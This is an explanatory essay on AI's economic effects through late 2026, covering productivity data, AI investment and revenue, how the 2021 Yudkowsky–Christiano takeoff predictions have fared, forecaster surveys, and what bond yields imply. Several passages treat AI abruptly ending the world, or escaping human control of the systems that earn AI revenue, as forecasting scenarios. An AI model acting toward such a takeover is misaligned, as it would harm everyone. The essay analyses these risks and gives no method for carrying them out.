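Users are a further bottleneck. About 100,000 new iPhone apps were released in April 2026, up from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before mid-2025, and the number of new Android apps and Chrome extensions also grew. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of these stores. The share of iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. Either many of the extra apps were poor, or people had no spare attention for them.

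These app figures exclude software that companies write for themselves or for other businesses, where much of the value may lie. They also cover little more than a year of AI agent use. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), another large study, finds a far smaller effect on coding itself. It estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States but has raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%. Results depend a lot on which tools and programmers researchers study.

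### Firms and the productivity J-curve

People Matters reports that in a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, 89% had seen no measurable effect of AI on labour productivity in the previous three years. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and found productivity gains that varied by sector. Both results can be true, because if one firm in nine gained 10% and the others gained nothing, the average gain would be about 1%.

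Adoption is still far from complete. In the Census Bureau's survey, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures published in August 2026 by the economist Alex Tabarrok and by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*. At that pace, it would take nearly five more years for half of firms to be using AI. A firm counts as using AI whether one employee uses a chatbot or the firm has rebuilt its operations around AI.

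Firms may have to reorganise before they gain much. Suppose a company with 100 workers and $10 million of yearly output assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI. Its measured output falls to $9 million, because the accounts don't count a better way of working as a product. If the ten then return to their usual jobs and everyone is 20% more productive, output rises to $12 million. Economists call this fall and later rise the productivity J-curve.

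Some evidence supports the recovery that the J-curve predicts. Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, trace productivity gains from AI investment to "organization capital", the knowledge of how to produce efficiently that a firm builds up through experience. They found the gains in jobs that require AI skills and build this kind of knowledge. The J-curve therefore gives a reason to expect larger gains later, but it can't show how large they will be. For a few years, a technology on the early part of the curve also looks the same as one that will never raise productivity.

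### Acemoglu's estimate and what has changed

Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate was an early attempt to predict the economy-wide total from results on single tasks. By Hulten's theorem, the gain is the product of two numbers:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saved

He started from a finding that AI could help with about 20% of the work in the American economy. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for only 23% of that work within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. Early experiments suggested that AI cut labour costs by about 27% on such tasks. Labour is a little over half of total cost, so the saving on the total cost of those tasks was about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.1% a year.

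The result changes a lot with the inputs.

| Share of work affected | Cost saved | Gain over ten years | Added growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 0.07 points |
| 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.3 points |
| 20% | 30% | 6% | 0.6 points |
| 50% | 30% | 15% | 1.4 points |

His low estimate of the share of work affected by AI looks dated because the tools have improved and spread so quickly. The experiments behind his estimate of cost savings tested early AI assistants for writing and customer support, before agents existed. In programming, Demirer and colleagues found that completion tools raised the number of recorded code changes by about 40% and that newer agents brought the total increase to 180%. Their results also show why his method can overstate the gain. If reviewing and testing cost as much as before, halving the cost of writing code reduces the cost of finished software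 by less than half.

Acemoglu's method also cannot describe an economy in which AI takes over most work, because Hulten's theorem holds only for small changes. Economists now use the models of weak links and complete automation for that case. Growth figures for the years up to 2026 are still consistent with Acemoglu's prediction. The extra 0.07 percentage points of growth a year that he predicted is smaller than the 0.1-point change that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) made to its 2026 growth forecast between July and October.

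### World and American growth

World output is still on trend. The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that the IMF puts world growth at 3.5% in 2025 and expects 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. The 2026 figure reflects a war in the Middle East that closed the Strait of Hormuz and raised oil prices by about 41%. Global Times' *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that the IMF expects the closure to reduce growth by about 0.3 percentage points, after other producers made up part of the shortfall.

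Investment in AI had the opposite effect. KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%* (2026) quotes the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, as calling it a key reason why world growth had stayed near 3%. The countries that performed best made AI hardware and depended little on imported energy. The steady total therefore combines two large changes that partly cancel out, as Yudkowsky's remark about a sum of many little things would suggest.

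Growth in the United States has been faster but uneven. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports a revised annual rate of 4.3% for July to September 2026, up from a first estimate of 3.4%. An annual rate is how much output would grow if the quarter's pace continued for a year, so the economy grew by about 1.1% in those three months. In the last quarter of 2025, the annual rate was only 0.2%. Even at a sustained 4.3% a year, output would take more than sixteen years to double.

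AI investment accounted for a large part of the growth. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that, in the first estimate, investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% and investment in software at 9.6%. But much of the equipment was imported, and GDP counts only what a country produces. If an American company buys a $100,000 server with $80,000 of imported parts, investment rises by $100,000, imports by $80,000 and GDP by only $20,000.

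Suppose computing equipment makes up 2% of American GDP and Americans make all of it. Growth of 37.4% in that equipment would then add about 0.75 percentage points to total growth.

| Share of the equipment that is imported | Added to US growth |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 points |
| Half | 0.37 points |
| Three quarters | 0.19 points |
| Nine tenths | 0.07 points |

Software, also about 2% of GDP, would add another 0.19 points. If between half and nine tenths of the equipment is imported, equipment and software together account for 0.3 to 0.6 points of the first estimate of 3.4%. This range leaves out data-centre buildings, which would raise it, and includes software unrelated to AI.

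AI investment also displaces other spending. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* notes that construction of business structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, partly because builders can't find enough workers. It attributes much of the growth in consumer spending to wealthy households whose shares have gained value, since wages have risen only about 0.6% faster than prices in a year. That growth depends on investors' expectations of AI and could reverse if share prices fell.

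None of this shows that AI has made American workers more productive. Building a data centre raises GDP during construction even if it is never put to good use. Evidence that AI is raising productivity would be more output from the firms that use it, and the surveys of executives show little of that so far.

### Capital spending and revenue

Companies are investing far more in AI than they earn from it. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Not all of this is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses.

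For the world, there are no imports to subtract, because a chip imported by America counts as output in the country that made it. The $315 billion increase is about 0.3% of a world economy of more than $100 trillion, close to the IMF's estimate of the net damage from the closed strait. The real effect is smaller, because the price of computers is rising and some of the workers and materials would otherwise have been used to build something else.

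The revenue figures are unaudited, and the latest come from unnamed sources. They are annualised, so they show what a company would earn in a year at its recent pace.

- **OpenAI.** Sherwood News (2026), in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, gives $6 billion for 2024 and more than $20 billion for 2025. Axios (September 2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, gives nearly $70 billion.
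- **Anthropic.** Reuters (August 2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, gives more than $65 billion at the end of July.

Together the two companies would earn about $135 billion a year, or slightly over 0.1% of world output. AI started at a similar share in the earlier calculation, where yearly doubling had no visible effect on world growth for about four years. But OpenAI's revenue has been more than tripling each year, close to the 3.2-fold limit above which a path fails the strict version of Christiano's doubling test.

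If the companies' combined revenue kept growing 3.3-fold a year and all of it added to output, it would raise world growth by about 0.3 percentage points in the first year, nearly 1 in the second and nearly 3 in the third. But some of this revenue replaces other spending, and few companies grow that fast for long. Still, the current figures are consistent with a small effect today and a visible one within a few years.

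### How the 2021 predictions have fared

Yudkowsky and Christiano each described what they expected to happen before any catastrophe. Few of their predictions had dates, and today's statistics often measure something slightly different from what they predicted.

| Prediction in 2021 | Situation in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano: Google spends hundreds of billions on automating AI research | Alphabet plans about $200 billion of capital spending for all purposes | Not yet, but much closer |
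| Christiano: AI revenue rises smoothly | Steep growth over several years, with no jump from nothing | Mostly right about the shape, too low on speed |
| Christiano: Nvidia falls relative to other AI companies, and computing gets cheaper | Nvidia's sales have doubled in a year, and computer prices are rising | Looks wrong, but sales don't settle a bet on share prices |
| Christiano: 10% world growth in some year "before doom" | 3.1% | Open |
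| Yudkowsky: trillions in AI revenue and investment are close to ruled out | Revenue is far below that, but four companies' investment has passed $1 trillion in two years | Holding for revenue, weakening for investment |
| Yudkowsky: heavy AI spending brings little GDP because of bureaucracy | World growth is on trend | Right about the result, less so about the reason |

Christiano meant his figure for Google as an example of things getting "crazy". SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (July 2026) reports that Alphabet plans to spend $195 to 205 billion, but that money also pays for its search engine and cloud business. Only part of it goes to research, though how much is unknown, and even less goes to automating research.

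He guessed that revenue from OpenAI's Codex, then a new coding model, would quickly reach something under $10 million a year and then double annually. Five doublings from $10 million make $320 million. The revenue reports don't give a separate figure for Codex's technology, but coding is one of the main uses of both companies' products, so the growth rate he guessed was almost certainly too low. He was right that no product would go from nothing to $100 billion a year. Yudkowsky also deserves some credit, because he said that if he had to bet on a big jump in revenue, he would choose a lightly regulated product such as Codex.

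It is also unclear how smooth the growth has been. In August 2026, the Business Times article *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* put OpenAI's revenue above $40 billion. About six weeks later, Axios put it near $70 billion. If both reports are right and use the same definition, revenue jumped sharply, but it is more likely that at least one is inaccurate.

Christiano expected competitors such as Google to erode Nvidia's high profit on each chip. Nvidia's revenue rose 106% in a year to $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026 (*Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*, Fortune, August 2026). The National Memo reports that computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter after falling for decades. Both figures count against his expectation, although a computer price index does not measure Nvidia's profit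 per chip, and Christiano named the chipmaker TSMC as a possible comparison for Nvidia's share price.

Yudkowsky called Christiano's picture of an industry with trillions in revenue and investment "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. That prediction hasn't clearly failed, because Christiano was speaking of research spending, and most of the trillion dollars that the four companies have committed is for buildings and chips. But Yudkowsky thought investment would grow rapidly only if AI could earn huge profits that regulators could not block, and investment has grown far faster than profits.

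Yudkowsky was more accurate about output. He granted that hundreds of billions in spending could add hundreds of billions to world GDP, which is roughly what has happened. But regulation is not the main reason the effect has been small so far. In software, AI's gains have shrunk because people must review the code and users have limited attention. This fits the views of economists who stress bottlenecks in general better than it fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on bureaucracy.

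### What steady growth is evidence of

A run of ordinary years is only weak evidence about which view is right. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance to AI mattering little, 20% to growth staying on trend until an abrupt end, and 40% to growth visibly accelerating first. If AI matters little, the chance of ordinary growth in a given year is 95%. If growth stays on trend until an abrupt end, there is a 5% chance each year that the end comes, and growth is otherwise just as steady, so the chance of an ordinary year is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. If growth accelerates first, the acceleration could begin in any year, so the chance is 85%.

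| View | At the start | After one ordinary year | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI matters little | 40% | 42% | 51% |
| On trend, then an abrupt end | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Visible acceleration first | 40% | 38% | 29% |

After five ordinary years, the odds of the abrupt-end view against the first view have fallen only from 1:2 to about 1:2.6. They fell because the world has not ended, and the growth figures contributed nothing to the change. If the yearly chance of an end were 1% instead of 5%, the odds would hardly move.

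Ordinary growth makes the third view less likely, but only slowly, because its supporters don't expect the acceleration to start at once. It would count more heavily against the view if AI could already do most jobs. A year of ordinary growth might then have only a 50% chance on Christiano's view, and two such years would cut its odds against either rival by more than two thirds.

Christiano argued in 2023 that revenue is better evidence. If takeoff is slow, AI revenue should pass through every level up to tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. A fast takeoff could begin when AI is earning almost any amount. He suggested a range from $10 million, if a few people in a basement start it, to $10 trillion, with each factor of ten equally likely. That range spans six factors of ten, so each one that revenue passes without a fast takeoff removes a sixth of the fast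 view's original probability.

When revenue reaches R dollars a year, the odds therefore shift towards slow takeoff by a factor of

6 / (13 − log₁₀ R)

The factor is 1.5 at $1 billion, 3 at $100 billion and 6 at $1 trillion. The reported revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has passed $100 billion. In the example above, five ordinary years raise the odds of an abrupt end against visible acceleration from 1 to 2 to about 2 to 3. A factor of 3 then lowers them to about 2 to 9, so the evidence from revenue outweighs the evidence from steady growth.

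A critic replied that expecting a fast takeoff does not imply any particular revenue for earlier, weaker AI. The critic added that the translation industry alone was supposedly worth $60 billion a year, so everyone should have expected AI to earn at least $1 billion. Christiano answered that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must believe that earlier AI will not transform the world. They must therefore expect its revenue to stay below some ceiling, he argued, and should lose confidence in a fast takeoff as revenue approaches that ceiling.

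The critic is right that the low end of Christiano's range was never very plausible. In 2021, Yudkowsky said that AI companions might be a $100 billion industry within ten years, so passing that level should count only a little against him. Christiano's argument will be much stronger if revenue grows smoothly from $1 trillion to $10 trillion, because Yudkowsky considered revenue in the trillions close to ruled out. Such growth would be evidence against an end that comes before AI has much economic effect, but it would not show that people still controlled the systems that produce the revenue.

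## What forecasters, economists and asset prices imply

Output data can't yet show which of the rival forecasts is right, but forecasters and investors have already taken positions on them. Users of one large forecasting site lean slightly towards Christiano's view, and most economists expect little change even if AI improves very fast. Interest rates are harder to interpret, because expected abundance and expected extinction should both raise them.

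### The doubling test as a public question

Since March 2018, the forecasting site Metaculus has put Christiano's test to its users in *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018). They estimate the chance that "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" will come before "the first 1 year interval in which world output doubles". Their combined forecast was 57% in both April and October 2025, and the middle half of answers in April ranged from 40 to 65%.

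Several related questions help interpret this number. Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022) covers Christiano's slower pair of doublings. WilliamKiely (2020), in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, asked about any four-year doubling before 2050. Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) assumes that human-level AI exists.

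| Question | Forecast, autumn 2025 | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling | 57% | 222 |
| Eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling | 61% | 45 |
| Any four-year doubling before 2050 | 43% | 92 |
| Growth of 30% in some year within 15 years of human-level AI | 58% | 174 |
| First year with output 30% above its previous peak | 2055 (middle half: 2035 to 2123) | 114 |

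The first and third forecasts look inconsistent. A one-year doubling normally counts as a four-year one too, so the 43% includes both fast and slow takeoffs. The chance of a slow takeoff before 2050, when Metaculus plans to settle the first question, therefore can't be higher than 43%. Different people answered the two questions, which may explain some of the gap. More likely, many forecasters answering the third question assume that growth will explode at some point and estimate only whether the takeoff will be slow or fast. If so, the two answers together give about a 25% chance of a slow takeoff before 2050, 18% for a fast one and 57% for neither.

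If AI killed everyone while output was still growing at 3% a year, neither doubling would have happened. The literal answer to the question would be no, just as it would be if growth stayed on trend forever. But nobody would be left to record the answer or score the forecasts. A forecaster who expects Yudkowsky's ending therefore has no incentive to lower their probability, so the 57% is best read as a forecast for futures in which people survive.

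### What economists and AI experts expect

The most detailed recent survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), the sample included 69 leading economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy research, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. Respondents estimated the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, with scenarios ranging from AI as a capable assistant to AI that surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks.

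Economists assign a 14% probability to rapid AI progress. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) reports a 61% probability for moderate and rapid progress combined, which leaves 39% for slow progress. Yet the median forecast for American growth was 2.5% a year in every group. Government agencies and private forecasters usually project 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run, so the typical respondent expects AI to add less than one percentage point to annual growth.

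The forecasts change little even if AI improves very fast. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the institute's figures for a world with rapid progress by 2030. In that scenario, American growth is 3.5% a year by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025. The share of adults in the labour force falls to 55%, and the richest tenth hold 80% of wealth. Even if these economists were convinced that AI will advance quickly, their forecasts would still be far from Christiano's. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* also finds that the experts disagree more about AI's economic effects than about the pace of AI progress.

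This looks very different from the Metaculus forecast of a 58% chance of 30% growth after human-level AI, but the two questions assume different things. An AI system that beats people at many tasks may still be unable to do others, and in models with bottlenecks most of the growth comes from automating the last tasks. Metaculus users also choose which questions to answer, so this one probably attracts people who already take explosive growth seriously.

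Medians also hide outliers. The panel's medians show no sign of explosive growth, but at least one member expects it. That superforecaster, who writes Bayesian Investor, expects world growth of at least 30% by 2040. He gave rapid progress a 49% chance, the highest of any superforecaster, and slow progress 3%, compared with 45% for superforecasters as a group.

Question wording can also distort such results. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its description of one question in *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier report on its panel of AI experts, according to the discussion of that report. The question asked people to predict how others would later judge AI progress. Predicting that a quarter of a panel will call progress rapid is different from giving rapid progress a 25% chance.

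Nobody can check the survey's forecasts for 2030 and 2050 yet, but an older survey allows a partial check on economists as a profession. In 2023, the Centre for Macroeconomics asked European economists how AI would affect world growth over the next decade. Of those who answered, 64% chose an increase "to 4-6%" and the rest chose no change, though many in the first group commented that they expected a smaller rise. World growth has since stayed below 4%. If it averages 3.3% for the first three years, it will have to average 4.3% over the other seven for the decade's average to reach 4%.

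### Where the main participants stand now

In a later online discussion, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff, by his own test, from 30% to between 40 and 50%. Almost all of that probability is for cases where the four-year doubling only just fails to finish in time. He gave less than 10% to the kind of sudden leap that Yudkowsky describes. He also guessed at perhaps a 30% chance that AI's trouble with long tasks would, by itself, keep people necessary for long enough to make takeoff clearly slow.

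Kokotajlo still expects a fast takeoff. In 2021 he put the probability at 70% in the everyday sense of the term and about 85% by Christiano's definition. He has since said that recent progress makes him more confident, because it suggests that superintelligence is only a few years away, too soon for weaker systems to double world output first.

Kokotajlo and Christiano can therefore both assign substantial probability to world output failing the test while expecting very different worlds, since output that narrowly failed would still accelerate visibly for years. In 2021, Yudkowsky thought that few combinations of technology and policy would produce a full four-year doubling of output before AI ends the world.

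Trammell puts about half his probability on growth never exceeding ten times today's rate. He is even less certain how fast growth would become if machines did take over everything. He bases his central estimate for that case on octopuses, some of which can multiply 250,000-fold in a year. Robots that copied themselves as fast would raise growth to around a million times its current rate or more, but his middle range for the peak runs from ten times to a trillion times today's rate. He also thinks regulation and slow adoption could delay the acceleration for two or three decades.

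Forecasts like these show what informed people believe and how much they disagree. They add little evidence about how AI would affect output, because the forecasters rely on the same models, history and early data as everyone else. Economists may agree with each other because they understand bottlenecks well, or because they share a habit of assuming that growth returns to trend.

### Why abundance and extinction would both raise interest rates

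Investors have more at stake than survey respondents do. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that investors' beliefs about AI should show in long-term real interest rates, which are what lenders earn after inflation. People who expect to be far richer in twenty years have less reason to save today, and those who expect to be dead by then have no reason to save for that date. In both cases, borrowers must offer higher rates to attract savings.

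The Ramsey rule puts this in numbers. With an extra term for the risk of extinction, it is

r = ρ + δ + g/ψ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly risk of extinction and g is the growth of consumption per person. The elasticity ψ measures how readily people move spending from one year to another when interest rates change. Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and ψ at 1. With no extinction risk, the real rate is then 2% if growth is 1%, and 31% if growth is 30%. Growth of 1% with roughly a one-in-four chance of extinction every year would also give a rate of about 31%.

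Those figures are calculated as if people were certain about what is coming. If they are uncertain, the price of a long-term bond reflects the chance of each outcome. At a real rate of 2%, a promise of $1 in thirty years is worth about $0.55 today. If buyers see a 10% chance that everyone will be dead by then, they will pay 10% less, or $0.49. If they instead see a 10% chance that growth jumps to 30% a year after the first decade, they would also pay about $0.49, because people in that future would be more than 400 times as rich and an extra dollar would be worth almost nothing to them.

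| Chance of the event within thirty years | 30-year real rate if the event is extinction | 30-year real rate if the event is explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 9.7% | 9.6% |

Rates therefore can't show which of the two outcomes investors expect. Low rates also don't rule out that investors see a small chance of explosive growth. Based on the table, a 10% chance would raise the 30-year rate by only about a third of a percentage point, which is easy to miss among the other influences on bonds.

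Chow and colleagues also tested the link between growth and real interest rates in past data. They measured real rates using bonds whose payments rise with inflation and, for a wider group of 89 countries, by subtracting professional inflation forecasts from ordinary bond yields. Countries had higher real rates when forecasters expected faster growth, and higher rates tended to come before faster growth. But these data cover differences of a few percentage points, and nobody has observed how savers behave when they expect 30% growth or extinction.

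### Real rates in 2026

In the online post that became their paper, Chow and colleagues pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either advanced AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it.

Real interest rates have risen a lot since the start of the decade. The real yield on 30-year US government bonds rose from −0.6% at the end of 2021 to 2.91% in July 2026 (Richter, 2026). On 23 November, real yields were 2.58% for five-year bonds, 2.78% for ten-year bonds and 3.19% for 30-year bonds (*US-Anleihen*, 2026). A few days earlier, the government had sold ten-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.903%, the highest at such an auction since July 2002 (*Inflationsgeschützte US-Anleihen*, 2026).

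Taken literally, the model above implies that a 30-year rate of 3.19% means about a 30% chance of explosive growth or extinction by the 2050s. The same method gives a negative probability when applied to the rate at the end of 2021. The result depends on what the rate would be without AI, and that baseline moves by several percentage points for other reasons. Richter attributes the negative rate of 2021 to the Federal Reserve's bond purchases during the pandemic. The ten-year real yield also reached 4.41% in January 2000, when few investors were probably thinking about general AI.

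The recent rise also has ordinary explanations. Mint's *Inflation isn't causing the bond selloff. Blame this instead* attributes it mainly to $40 trillion of government debt and a growing reliance on private buyers, who want a higher return for holding long-term bonds. Companies are also borrowing heavily to pay for AI. They issued nearly $1.7 trillion of debt of all kinds in the first eight months of 2026, 27% more than a year earlier. AI can therefore raise interest rates through borrowing to build data centres, even if no investor expects explosive growth.

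In March 2026, Halperin still saw a gap between Silicon Valley's growth expectations and what interest rates implied. *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a Mercatus Center interview, covers why those expectations weren't yet showing in rates. Central bankers have also taken up the subject, and Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) cite the argument in a paper on the long-run real rate.

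### Can anyone profit from the forecast?

Market prices are informative only if better-informed traders can profit by correcting them. A trader who thinks real rates are too low can bet against long-term bonds. If the 30-year rate rises from 3% to 5%, a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at maturity loses about 45% of its value. The trader gains when the rate rises, which can happen long before any AI catastrophe.

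But the bet pays only if other investors change their minds in time. On Christiano's forecast they would, because growth would visibly accelerate for years. On Yudkowsky's forecast, output would stay on trend until the end, so other investors might never change their minds and the trader would die before the bet paid off. The only other way to gain is to borrow money and spend it now, but lenders limit how much anyone can borrow, and a borrower who is wrong about the date has to repay. Low interest rates are therefore better evidence against expected abundance than against an abrupt end.

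Asset prices also depend on how much money the believers control. If people with 2% of the world's wealth are sure that AI will transform the economy, their trades may hardly move the market for government debt. In the comments on a forum copy of the original post, *AGI and the EMH*, one reader argued that traders may ignore the subject precisely because they can't profit from studying it. A market could therefore be efficient in the usual sense even if its prices contain very little information about AI.

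### When faster growth would not raise rates

Other objections concern the step from growth to interest rates. Uncertainty alone can cancel the effect of faster expected growth on rates, because people save more when they fear a bad outcome. With ψ at 1, uncertainty lowers the real rate by half the variance of growth. If AI raises expected growth from 1% to 3%, the rate should rise from 2% to 4%. But if AI also raises the standard deviation of growth to 20 percentage points, the rate stays at 2%.

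Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can mean different things. Chow and colleagues accept a version of this objection, based on Trammell's work on new goods. If AI keeps inventing things that people badly want, an extra dollar stays valuable however rich they become, so they have as much reason to save as before and growth need not raise interest rates. The same could happen if people care mainly about being richer than their neighbours. In both cases, extinction risk would still raise rates.

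Faster growth could even lower interest rates if its gains went to a few people. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth jumps from 2% to 11%, but the return on safe assets falls to near zero. The extra return on shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. His earlier *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) found that competition for a share of AI wealth could push rates up before the technology arrives. These opposite results are a good reason for caution about inferring AI forecasts from bond yields.

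### Bond prices around new AI models

A more promising test is to look at how rates change when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studied US government bond yields before and after 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks, whereas the simple version of Chow and colleagues' argument implies that good news about AI should raise them.

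To sort good news from bad, Andrews and Farboodi checked whether the Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier or later around each release. It moved earlier for 17 releases, and the fall in yields was concentrated around those releases. They also drew random dates from the same years to see how often chance would produce such large falls. After adjusting for the number of bonds tested, they found that it would do so about 4% of the time for a window of fifteen trading days on each side of a release. For a thirty-day window the figure was 13%, so the longer-lasting effect is less certain.

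In the simplest model, the average release either lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. If the effects of all 30 releases were permanent and added together, expected growth would have fallen by about 1.5 points, which is most of the typical 2% annual growth in output per person. If the releases instead lowered the chance of an extreme outcome, then on the same assumptions investors must have initially put that chance at 2.9% a year or more. Neither is easy to believe, which makes explanations outside the simple model more plausible.

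One such explanation, from Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron's *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, is that faster productivity growth would raise tax revenue and make government debt safer, so investors would accept a lower yield. Another possibility is that AI's gains go to wealthy people who save much of what they earn and put part of it into bonds. But Björkegren's follow-up, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), finds that yields fell around releases of models that companies keep to themselves and rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

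Andrews and Farboodi also describe a way to detect changes in the chance of an extreme outcome. They compare ordinary and inflation-linked bonds that pay out on the same date. Both would be worthless after extinction, and an extra dollar from either would be worthless in a world of unlimited abundance. A change in the chance of either outcome therefore moves both prices by the same proportion and leaves their ratio unchanged. If the ratio moves, beliefs about less extreme futures must have changed. The method can't distinguish extinction from abundance.

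### What share prices could add

Share prices might distinguish expected growth from expected extinction, because growth can increase a company's profits and extinction ends them. But higher interest rates also reduce what future profits are worth today, and which effect is larger depends on ψ. Suppose dividends grow as fast as the economy, investors face no other risk and impatience is 3%. A share's price is then its yearly dividend divided by r − g, where r is the interest rate and g is the growth rate.

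| ψ | Growth of 1% | Growth of 3% | Growth of 1%, with a 1% yearly extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 67 | 29 |
| 1 | 33 | 33 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 17 | 20 |

If ψ is 2, expected growth raises share prices and extinction risk lowers them, so economists could distinguish the two beliefs by looking at share prices and interest rates together. If ψ is 0.5, both beliefs lower share prices. Chow and colleagues regard share prices as a less reliable guide than interest rates because economists usually choose values of ψ between 0.2 and 2. The share prices of AI companies are even harder to interpret, since they can soar on expectations that those companies will take business from others.

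Mint's *Inflation protection is on sale* described high share valuations alongside a 30-year real rate of about 3% in August 2026. If ψ is above one, that combination fits expectations of faster growth better than fear of extinction. Heavy borrowing to build data centres, together with hopes for AI companies' profits, would produce the same combination.
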